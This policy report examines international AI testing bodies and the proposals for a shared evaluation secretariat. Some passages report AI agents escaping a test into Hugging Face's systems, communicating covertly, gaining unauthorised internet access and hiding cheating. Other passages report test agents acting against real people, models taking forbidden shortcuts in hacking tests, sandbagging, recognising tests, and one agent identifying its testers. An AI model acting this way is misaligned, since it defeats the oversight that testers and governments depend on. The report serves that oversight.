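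That month, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also completed their first joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for independent testers who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers. It advises them to grade every model the same way, but to vary the instructions if they want to find out the most each model can do. It also advises checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample, which is good advice given the 59 answers the AI grader wrongly accepted in Japan.

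The guide leaves out most of the tests that governments worry about.

| Left out of the guide | What it involves | Had members tried it together? |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests | Attacking a model to find weaknesses in its safeguards | Yes, with the jailbreaking prompts of early 2025 |
| Agent tests | Giving a model tools and a longer task | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Propensity tests | Measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Partly, for example when agents met requests for fraud |
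| Human uplift studies | Measuring how much better people do a task with AI than without it | Not in the three exercises |
| Expert assessment | Having specialists judge whether a model works at a professional level | Not in the three exercises |
| Interpretation of results | Deciding what a score means | Only informally, in discussing their own results |

It also excludes the writing of new tests and the newer field of "open-world" evaluation.

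### Why the guide is so narrow

The network says new testing companies will probably start with automated tests, so a guide to these will help the most people soonest. Its members say they will turn to agents next. The joint exercises support this practical explanation, because the agent tests of 2025 had so many faulty tools and disputed grades that a guide based on them might have been premature. The network also started with school maths in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the word "safety" was still in its name.

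The other explanation is political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute's statement on the eight points, says the institute "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, along with good measurement science. It adds that the agreement reflects much of the institute's own work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. The network's guide also builds on that draft. Other governments presumably pursue their interests in the network too, but few could have supplied the draft. The statement also lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the institute's aims, so China seems unlikely to join soon.

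The practical explanation seems better than the political one for the guide's lack of agent tests. The guide refers readers who want to test agents to the same American document, among others, so the US government was evidently willing to publish advice on agents. The practical explanation works less well for the lack of guidance on interpreting results, which the network could have discussed at least for simple tests. Governments disagree about what counts as dangerous, and a guide that told testers how to decide this would have brought the disagreement into the network. The test-ban monitors also leave the final judgement to governments, which has helped them to keep working.

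The practical explanation will look stronger if the next guide covers agents, as the members have promised, but years without anything on red-team tests or interpretation would favor the political explanation.

### Whether permanent staff would have done better

The institutes completed three exercises in about nine months without a headquarters or a treaty. There is no similar network with permanent staff to compare them with, so the record does not show whether they need a secretariat or whether one would have prevented the misnamed file and the swapped results. A secretariat might have kept the translations in order and repeated the same test every year, but its members might also have spent those nine months negotiating its budget.

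Comparing the network before and after Britain became coordinator is not very informative either, because the network's name and kind of work changed at about the same time and the models kept improving. The ten members were also on fairly good terms when they started, so their record shows that friendly governments can test together, which is easier than getting rivals to do so. As far as the published descriptions show, the joint exercises did not need a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

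The network has been least useful in securing access to unreleased models. Britain was coordinating it in September 2026 when the White House asked American developers to keep their new models from British testers. Membership gave Britain no right to the models, because its institute relies on voluntary agreements with the companies. An international staff without a right of access would have been in the same position. By October the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

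Proposals to give the network a secretariat therefore have to rest on other evidence for now. The next change of coordinator may provide a little evidence. If Britain's successor can easily take over the test software, translated prompts and grading notes, the network will have lost little by having no staff of its own. The case for a permanent office will be stronger if the next exercise has to start from scratch.

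## Observation: international scientific reports on AI

The evaluation network has no staff of its own, but two international groups that review evidence on AI do have secretariats. One group writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Their members read what companies, universities and testing institutes have published, judge how strong the evidence is, and summarise it for governments, but neither group tests models. Both published reports in 2026 without American support.

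### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned a review of the science on advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio chairs the review. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list fourteen secretariat staff. Nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Finlay describes the report as UK-funded, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

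More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, have each nominated someone to an advisory panel. The writers send early drafts to outside specialists, then send a full draft to the panel and also to companies, campaign groups and a group of senior researchers. The governments' nominees may give "technical feedback only". The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility for the text, so no government can block a sentence.

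A government that dislikes a report can say so publicly. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Irish representative published a brief dissent to the interim international scientific report, complaining that its tone was "excessively negative". The 2026 edition has a general disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. The Irish note is more useful to readers than the disclaimer because it shows who disagreed and about what.

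The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce, but the United States declined to endorse the 2026 one. Bengio confirmed this and said that the Americans had commented on earlier drafts. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were withdrawing from international commitments, as they did that January with the World Health Organization. Their refusal did not delay the report, which came out in time for the AI summit in Delhi later the same month. American academics still helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

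The report depends much more on Britain. The British government set the procedures on its own, and the first mandate lasted only a year. If Britain lost interest, the report would need a new host and new funding.

### How governments created the UN panel

The UN General Assembly created its panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the panel presents its annual report. Negotiators had disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a way to give the panel administrative guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI, so this is an insider's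 account from one side.

The governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's members to write their own procedures. The governments' disagreement seems to have given the experts more freedom, although theorists of delegation expect divided governments to be reluctant to empower experts.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries after an open call for members, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality. They include two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

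### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The result was 117 to 2, according to the UN meeting record. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Her argument describes the panel poorly, because the panel cannot make rules or examine military uses of AI. But the United States could reasonably expect other governments to use the panel's findings to justify rules later, since many of the panel's supporters hope they will.

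Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, the expert nominated by Russia. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest.

The Assembly decided by majority vote, so the United States could only record its objection. If consensus had been required, it could have kept all 40 experts from taking their seats. The United States also could not prevent the two American members from taking part, since they do not represent their government.

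Britain voted in favour but asked the new members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

### Who supports the panel and who pays

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had not wanted that office in charge, because UN agencies compete for money and for a role in AI. They preferred to draw on several agencies, and the secretariat includes people from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, among others.

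The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names 21 people in the secretariat in its first report. The UN's university employs the three who help with drafting, but the panel tells them what to write. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. These arrangements give the panel control over its text, but the panel, which meets mostly by video, still needs the secretariat for fundraising and logistics.

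The panel's money comes from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose wealth comes from the technology industry. The United States therefore cannot stop the panel by withholding a contribution. But the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without these donors, and losing one or two of them could seriously damage it.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel named its donors without giving amounts or conditions. Members must disclose their interests, but the report did not include their declarations. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish individual declarations and to set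 up a committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict of interest.

Ahmed (2026) sharpened the complaint in September, alleging in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it was assessing. Publishing the declarations earlier would have made the allegation easier to judge, though such ties would not prove that anyone changed a finding.

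### What the panel found about testing

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. It reported that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure it.

- Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.
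- Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training.
- The best models now get nearly full marks on many tests, so the scores no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.
- Some models can recognise a test. They might then hide a dangerous ability, either on their own account or because somebody has told them to.
- Agents work for long periods with little supervision, and several agents together may do things that none would do alone.

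The panel suggested harder tests in realistic settings, tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. It also recommended testing the whole system, including its tools and users, instead of the model alone. Bengio and colleagues had similarly warned in February that if models recognise tests, dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than it appears, because the groups behind them overlap. Bengio chairs the February report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the February report, and the panel cites that report for some of its main points about testing.

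Both groups also rely on other people's tests. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticised developers for assessing themselves, then used figures from developers and people close to them without explaining how it had corrected for bias. The panel had little choice, since its mandate is to review existing research and it has no right to examine a secret model. Some of the inspection tools it recommends require access to a model's internal workings, and the panel acknowledges that outsiders can use them on closed models only if trusted testers get deeper access. The group that produced the February report has no right of access either.

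### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN panel may also publish short briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software tool not meant for communication between agents. They also gained unauthorised access to the internet and concealed attempts to cheat. The companies involved presumably supplied these counts, since the panel could not demand their records.

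The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, offers two explanations for the incidents. The simpler one is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which is close to Yann LeCun's view of such incidents. The second, which the panel found more worrying, is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict that humans would lose control of AI.

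Members kept to this distinction when presenting the brief. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, as saying "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio separated what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

A brief that appears within months can inform an ongoing debate, as this one did. But Oweke notes that such a brief gets less scientific checking than an annual report, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version".

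### How governments approve climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works much more slowly and gives governments far more say. Governments help decide which questions a report covers, and they comment on drafts. Scientists write the long chapters from published research and draft a summary for policymakers. Representatives of 195 governments then go through the summary line by line and must approve it before publication. They can argue about how to word a finding or whether to mention it, but the scientists remain responsible for the underlying evidence.

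| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists | Researchers led by Bengio | 40 experts |
| What governments may do | Approve the summary line by line | Comment on a draft through their nominees | Appoint the members |
| Time needed | Five to seven years | About a year | About three months for the first report |
| American position in 2026 | Ordered withdrawal | Declined to endorse | Voted against the appointments |

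In return for this work, governments accept the findings as partly their own. Pouget and colleagues write that this helps the findings pass directly into national and international policy. They also see value in the negotiation itself, because the officials who approve a summary often take part in other talks on the same subject.

Approval lengthens an already long process, and Oweke reports that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Critics have also accused the climate panel of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. This is plausible, since a summary can state only what the most reluctant government will accept. But Pouget and colleagues report it as an accusation, and scientists might have been cautious without pressure from diplomats. Comparing the scientists' drafts with the approved summaries would provide better evidence.

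The delay would matter more for AI than for climate. The UN panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would more than triple in one year and grow more than a thousandfold in six. Governments that took six years to approve a summary would be endorsing a description of very old systems. The biodiversity panel, which has a less detailed approval process, takes about three years, which would still be too slow for test results.

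### Whether to keep governments out of the text

Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the UN should produce a slow, broad report with governments closely involved, while a separate group of scientists wrote a quick annual report on advanced AI. They thought that a purely scientific UN panel might lose the main benefit of working through the UN, which is that nearly every government belongs to it. The UN created a largely independent panel anyway. There are now two quick reports on AI by independent experts, but none that governments approve in the way they approve the climate panel's reports.

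The best argument for involving governments is that they can easily ignore a text they had no part in writing. Developing countries have another reason to want a say, because experts who live near the leading companies may overlook the problems those countries face. China, for example, asked the panel to treat help for poorer countries as a core issue. Tucker and colleagues similarly question why the panel gave so much attention to the most advanced models and to catastrophes when ordinary AI systems are already causing visible harm.

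However, government approval does not guarantee lasting acceptance. The United States helped approve climate summaries under earlier presidents, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered it to leave the climate panel. Line-by-line approval of an AI report would also have given the American delegation a chance to delay the text in February or July.

For findings about the newest models, speed probably matters more than formal approval. Governments can still comment on drafts and publish their objections, as Ireland did, and scientists should publish their disagreements too. Ressa told reporters that the UN panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This kept out weakly supported claims but may also have hidden real disputes. The panel's mandate is to document disagreement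 as well as consensus, yet its report notes only that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to set out competing views and explain how it makes decisions when members disagree, which is close to what Britain had asked for in February.

### Signs of influence

Governments have begun to use the UN panel's work. At the Geneva Dialogue in July, the Costa Rican co-chair of a session on safety quoted the panel's figures on how few countries build notable models, according to the transcript of the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. She asked governments to agree on shared terms, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages before the next Dialogue in 2027. Her co-chair, Finlay, wanted to connect the panel with the evaluation network, whose members do test models. The EU stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline, according to Tanner and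 colleagues. The United States sent a White House adviser even though it had voted against the panel's members.

None of this shows that a government changed a policy because of what it read. Costa Rica might have made the same requests without the panel's figures. The panel's September brief came out on the same day as the Norwegian and Finnish call for mandatory testing, so it can hardly have persuaded leaders to sign a text they had already negotiated. To establish the panel's influence, researchers would need to find a law, budget or testing requirement that officials changed after reading its work, but the panel published its first report only in July 2026.

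## Which AI testing tasks an international staff could do

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report only review tests that others have run. An international staff could also help with the testing itself. The table lists seven tasks, starting with those that need the least agreement and access.

| Task | What others must hand over | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and report templates | Agreement on wording | Testers keep using their own forms |
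| A bank of private test questions | Questions from national institutes | The questions leak to a developer |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | Scores, instructions and records of the model's answers | An institute keeps secret the method that explains a gap |
| Proficiency tests and accreditation | Governments' consent to the grading of their institutes | Institutes learn to find planted abilities but miss real ones |
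| A clearing house for incident reports | Accounts of failures from companies and governments | Companies stay silent |
| Tests on released models | Nothing, if anyone can download the model | The results come too late |
| Tests before release in a secure facility | The unreleased model, and often the consent of the developer's government | The developer or its government refuses |

This order is approximate. Staff can test a downloadable model without anyone's permission, but they would need governments' permission to publish findings about a named company's product.

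### Shared terms and report templates

Staff would collect the terms that institutes already use, propose a definition for each, and publish a form for testers to fill in. Even basic words cause confusion. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science call a set of test tasks an "evaluation" in their July guide, but note that others call it a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity.

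*Audit Cards* (2025) treats the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency and proposes a standard record for each audit. The Canadian institute suggests similar contents in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). Testers should state the purpose, the method, the exact model and set-up, and the uncertainty, but they could leave out dangerous details.

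*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that shared protocols mostly record what everyone already knows, so rivals risk little by agreeing on them. But governments and companies also use standard-setting to promote their own interests. A template that suits one country's software would give other countries a reason to ignore it.

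### A bank of private test questions

Keeping test questions private makes it harder for a model to memorise the answers during training. Institutes would write the questions and check one another's, and the staff would store them in a bank. For each exercise, the staff would draw a random sample, send it to the testers and retire it afterwards. If there were four exercises a year and three institutes each used a different set of 200 questions in each one, the bank would need 2,400 new questions a year.

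Staff could also stop testers from accidentally inflating their scores. Testers usually try several instructions to see which works best. If they choose the instructions using the same questions that produce the reported score, the score will be too high. The network's members suggest using 70–80% of the questions for these trials and keeping 20–30% for the final score. Staff could hold back the final questions until a tester has settled on a method.

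Governments might still withhold their best questions about weapons. Leaks are the bigger danger, because testers who use a company's online service send their questions to that company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods for protecting both the tester's and the developer's secrets. A simpler precaution is to keep some questions unused. If a model later does much better on the used questions than on equally hard unused ones, somebody has probably trained it on the used ones.

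### A worked comparison between three institutes

Suppose Institutes A, B and C each draw 200 questions at random from one large bank and test the same model. A reports a score of 58%, B 62% and C 71%. The standard error of each score is √(p(1 − p)/200), where p is the share of correct answers. This gives about 3.5 percentage points for A, 3.4 for B and 3.2 for C.

To compare two institutes' scores, staff need the standard error of the difference. For A and C, it is √(3.5² + 3.2²), or about 4.7 points.

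| Institutes | Gap in points | Standard error of the difference | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 9 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| A and C | 13 | 4.7 | 2.7 |

If all three had tested in the same way, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between A and B about 40% of the time, so that gap needs no explanation. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between A and C less than 1% of the time for a given pair. Staff would naturally notice the widest of the three gaps, and allowing for that raises the figure a little, but it is still below 2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between A and C.

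The gap between B and C is harder to interpret. The staff could ask both institutes to repeat the test on the same 200 questions, so that neither gets an easier set. Suppose the scores are the same again, and the model answers 22 questions correctly only in C's run and 4 only in B's. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 2.5 points, which makes the 9-point gap 3.6 standard errors.

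To explain the gap between A and C, staff would first check that both had tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards. Then they could separate grading from elicitation:

1. They regrade C's answers with A's grading software, and C's score falls from 71% to 66%.
2. A repeats its test with C's instructions and its own grader, and its score rises from 58% to 65%.

In this example, grading explains 5 points of the gap and elicitation explains 7. The remaining point could easily be due to chance. Staff could then read a sample of the disputed answers to find out which grader was wrong. They would report the score under each set-up and explain the difference. They would not have to decide whether 65% is dangerous or whether the company may release the model.

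The amount of computing power agents can use is also worth checking, because researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute found that increasing it changes the agents' measured ability. The network saw almost no such effect in its 2025 hacking tests, so this setting may matter more for newer models.

Testers may also treat cheating differently. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to take forbidden shortcuts, in anywhere from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An institute that counts these runs as successes could report a noticeably higher score than one that excludes them.

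### Testing the testers

All three institutes might still make the same mistake, so staff would also need to set proficiency tests whose answers they already know, as the OPCW does for chemical laboratories. They could train a hidden ability into a downloadable model and send it to each institute along with some untouched models. Institutes would gain marks for finding the ability and lose marks for false alarms. AISI has used a similar "auditing game" to compare ten ways of detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability.

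Staff could accredit institutes that pass several tests in a row. This would give governments a technical reason to accept a foreign institute's results, though they would still have to agree to do so. Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards in September, and Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* lists the recognition of foreign evaluations among the questions the convention would leave open.

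Accreditation could also create false confidence. An ability that staff add to a model after its original training may be much easier to find than one that emerged during that training. Staff would have to keep changing which abilities they hide and how they hide them. Governments should treat a pass only as evidence of basic competence.

### Collecting incident reports

A clearing house would receive reports of AI incidents, remove names and details that could help an attacker, look for common causes, and warn other testers. On 28 July 2026, security monitors at AISI noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents in a routine hacking test had begun acting against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to find out what the models could really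 do.

OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar accidents in their own tests. A prompt report of one accident could lead other testers to check their own internet connections. AISI published an account of its incident, but many companies and governments may prefer not to. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that journalists do not hear about.

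Governments would have to report failures on their own networks as well. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics site, Biometric Update reports. A later review found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data.

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that common standards for reporting incidents can be set before there is political agreement. This is probably right, since governments can agree on what counts as an incident without admitting to one. Getting companies to report incidents will be harder, because they may fear lawsuits and those that look hardest for incidents will appear to have the most. Staff could promise not to publish counts by company, but under a voluntary system they would never know how many incidents they had missed.

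### Testing released models

To test a downloadable model, staff would save an exact copy, run the same tests with its safeguards on and off, and publish the results. If a company offers a model only as an online service, staff could test it as ordinary customers, but the safeguards would stay on and the company could close their account.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. They found it was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Chinese officials could reasonably point out that rival governments had chosen both the model and the test. An international staff could test models from every country on the same terms.

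Such tests can also show when abilities already seen in closed models become available to everyone. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use the time between closed and open releases to repair their systems. But AISI warns that once a dangerous model is available for download, people can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Staff who test a model after its release can help others prepare, but they can't recall the copies.

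### Testing before release

For an unreleased model, staff and the developer would first agree on the tests and on which results could leave the building. The model would run on computers with no outside connection. Testers would bring their questions, and both sides would check the results before anyone took them away. Testers learn more if they can study the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but deeper access makes the model easier to steal or alter. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving evaluators access similar to what employees have.

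Developers sometimes give foreign governments access to their models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the model was announced. But AISI is well funded and based in a country allied to the United States, so an international staff with Chinese or Russian members should not expect the same access.

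Building a secure facility is hard too. AISI researchers put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment to see what it could learn. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. In October 2026 AISI described new security measures for its tests and the work still to be done. An international facility would need at least the same protection, and precautions against spying by its own members.

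### How quickly tests age

A practical objection to a permanent testing staff is that its tests could be out of date before governments approved them, as AISI's hacking tests illustrate. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the attack, which had 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also solved a second network that had defeated the first version.

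AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

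The result does not show that these models can break into any well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. But the models might have done better with more computing power or human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

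Zero Energy was still useful because it separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol. When models always succeed, testers can also compare how much time and money they need. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Regularly replacing a test's questions can keep it useful for longer. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may have been harder, but the rebuilt test could again distinguish between strong models. International staff would therefore need money and permission to keep writing new tests.

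### When models recognise a test

Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in ordinary use, or hide what they can do. Testers cannot rule this out by reading a model's reasoning because, as the network's members note in their guide, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The possibility that a model is holding back mostly weakens reassuring results, because a low score may not mean the model is incapable. A high score is still good evidence of ability once testers have checked for cheating, since a model cannot break into a network by pretending to be skilled.

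International staff could make the problem worse if every institute used the same software and style of question, because developers' training might unintentionally teach models to recognise that style. To reduce this risk, the staff could keep the tasks and grading rules the same but vary the wording, file names and layout.

The staff could also measure how much clues that a task is a test change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of tasks when the instructions mention a test and 12% when the staff remove every clue they can find. The staff would know the first figure was too low, and the second might be too low as well. They should report both and compare them with the model's behaviour after release, because no test before release can fully establish how a model will behave once it believes nobody is watching.

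### Results that staff cannot publish

Some test results would help people do harm. A report on biological weapons might reveal which instructions made a model useful, or draw attention to a method that few people had considered. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for such tests.

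An international staff could publish the score, its uncertainty and a general description of the method. It could send the developer the exact instructions that defeated the safeguards, so that the developer could fix them. Deciding what to tell other governments would be harder. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. The case-by-case decisions would probably cause the most arguments in an organisation that included rivals.

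Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, so a second institute could repeat the secret part of a test and publish whether it got the same result. Outsiders would still have to trust the institutes, but they wouldn't have to rely on just one. Sometimes even publishing a score is risky, because criminals could use it to find the downloadable model that is best at hacking. Staff could then delay publication while they warn the people who defend likely targets.

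### What rivals could learn from each other

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rival countries cooperate on AI safety. Cooperation may make AI more powerful everywhere, help one country catch up with another, expose secrets about other technology, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Elicitation illustrates the second risk. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and developers later built the same instruction into some products. A government that shares its best method for getting a model to hack may therefore be showing others how to build a better hacking tool. Tests for false or biased answers carry less risk.

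The researchers judge shared protocols and verification research safer for rivals to cooperate on than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure such as computers. Verification here means checking a particular claim, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The researchers based this ranking on reasoning and did not measure how much information past projects had leaked. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, so Chinese officials might rank the risks differently.

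Rivals may still be able to share part of an evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues think that general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, probably reveals little sensitive information. International staff could maintain a common program, publish its code so that anyone could look for hidden flaws, and let each government add its own secret questions. Rivals would know how the program ran and graded a test without seeing the questions. They would have to trust that the questions were good, unless an institute they accepted could inspect them.

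The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, allowed only approved sensors and limited how much detail they could record. Governments could set similar limits for AI tests at a secure facility by deciding beforehand whether inspectors would leave with a single score, a score for each type of task, or the model's full answers. The United States and Russia have both left the treaty, so even a carefully limited right to observe may not last.

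## Proposed designs for an AI evaluation secretariat

No organisation yet has the authority to run a shared AI testing facility or to limit what inspectors may take away from it. Researchers, governments and companies have proposed several bodies that might take on part of this work. In some proposals, the body's staff would help national institutes test models. In others, they would review governments' laws or track computer chips. In one, developers would set their own standards.

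### A small office for the evaluation network

The most modest proposal would give the existing network of national institutes its own staff. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed this just before the network's first meeting in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The staff would organise meetings, pass information between institutes and deal with other international bodies. People from the most developed institutes, then the British and American ones, would fill a few permanent posts. Other leading members would take turns filling one to three more.

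Countries with established institutes would be core members, who vote, lead working groups and see everything the network shares. Countries new to AI safety would be associate members, who join working groups and see some of the material but have no vote. Companies, universities and other organisations could be observers and join particular projects. These tiers would let members work with China without giving it a vote, either by making it an associate or by inviting only certain Chinese institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Lab.

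Adan and colleagues advised against giving the network access to unreleased models. A leak could help others copy a model, and the companies and the two leading institutes would probably rather keep their own arrangements. The researchers also suspected that developers cooperate with the American and British governments because they are based in those countries and feel pressure from them. The network has no similar leverage over developers. In September 2026, even Britain could not count on access once the White House objected, which supports this advice.

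The idea of permanent American posts looks weaker in hindsight. The United States is not listed as a participant in two of the network's three joint exercises, so an office that relied on American staff might have stalled. The network has instead moved towards having one institute do the central work, an alternative the researchers mentioned.

### A permanent office for the AI summits

Governments created the evaluation network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, part of a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. The series has hosts planned until 2028 but no permanent staff. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) argue that the series still depends on informal rules, an improvised secretariat and the host's preferred agenda. They want a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and two tracks of participation, presumably a broad one for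 the public and a narrower one for frontier AI. They also want separate technical meetings, so that larger public events do not crowd out work on the most advanced models.

The briefing updates a memo that Velasco and Trager (2025) led the year before. Its fourteen authors include Yoshua Bengio, as well as Ranjit Lall and Julia Morse, who did much of the research on staff autonomy and financial blacklists.

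A permanent summit office could help testers keep their mandate when the host changes, though it would not run tests itself. A host government that cares mostly about investment can easily leave testing off the agenda for a year. The office's staff could bring unfinished technical business to the next meeting, but they could not make leaders discuss it.

### A standards body that reviews governments

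In a *Foreign Affairs* essay of 3 December, Trager (2026) proposes a body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' financial laws and lists the countries that fall short. Leaders or ministers would found it by declaration, and its members would agree on AI safety standards. The standards might require governments to make companies accept monitoring and outside evaluations. When AI systems develop their successors with little human involvement, the standards might also require close supervision and a way to stop the work.

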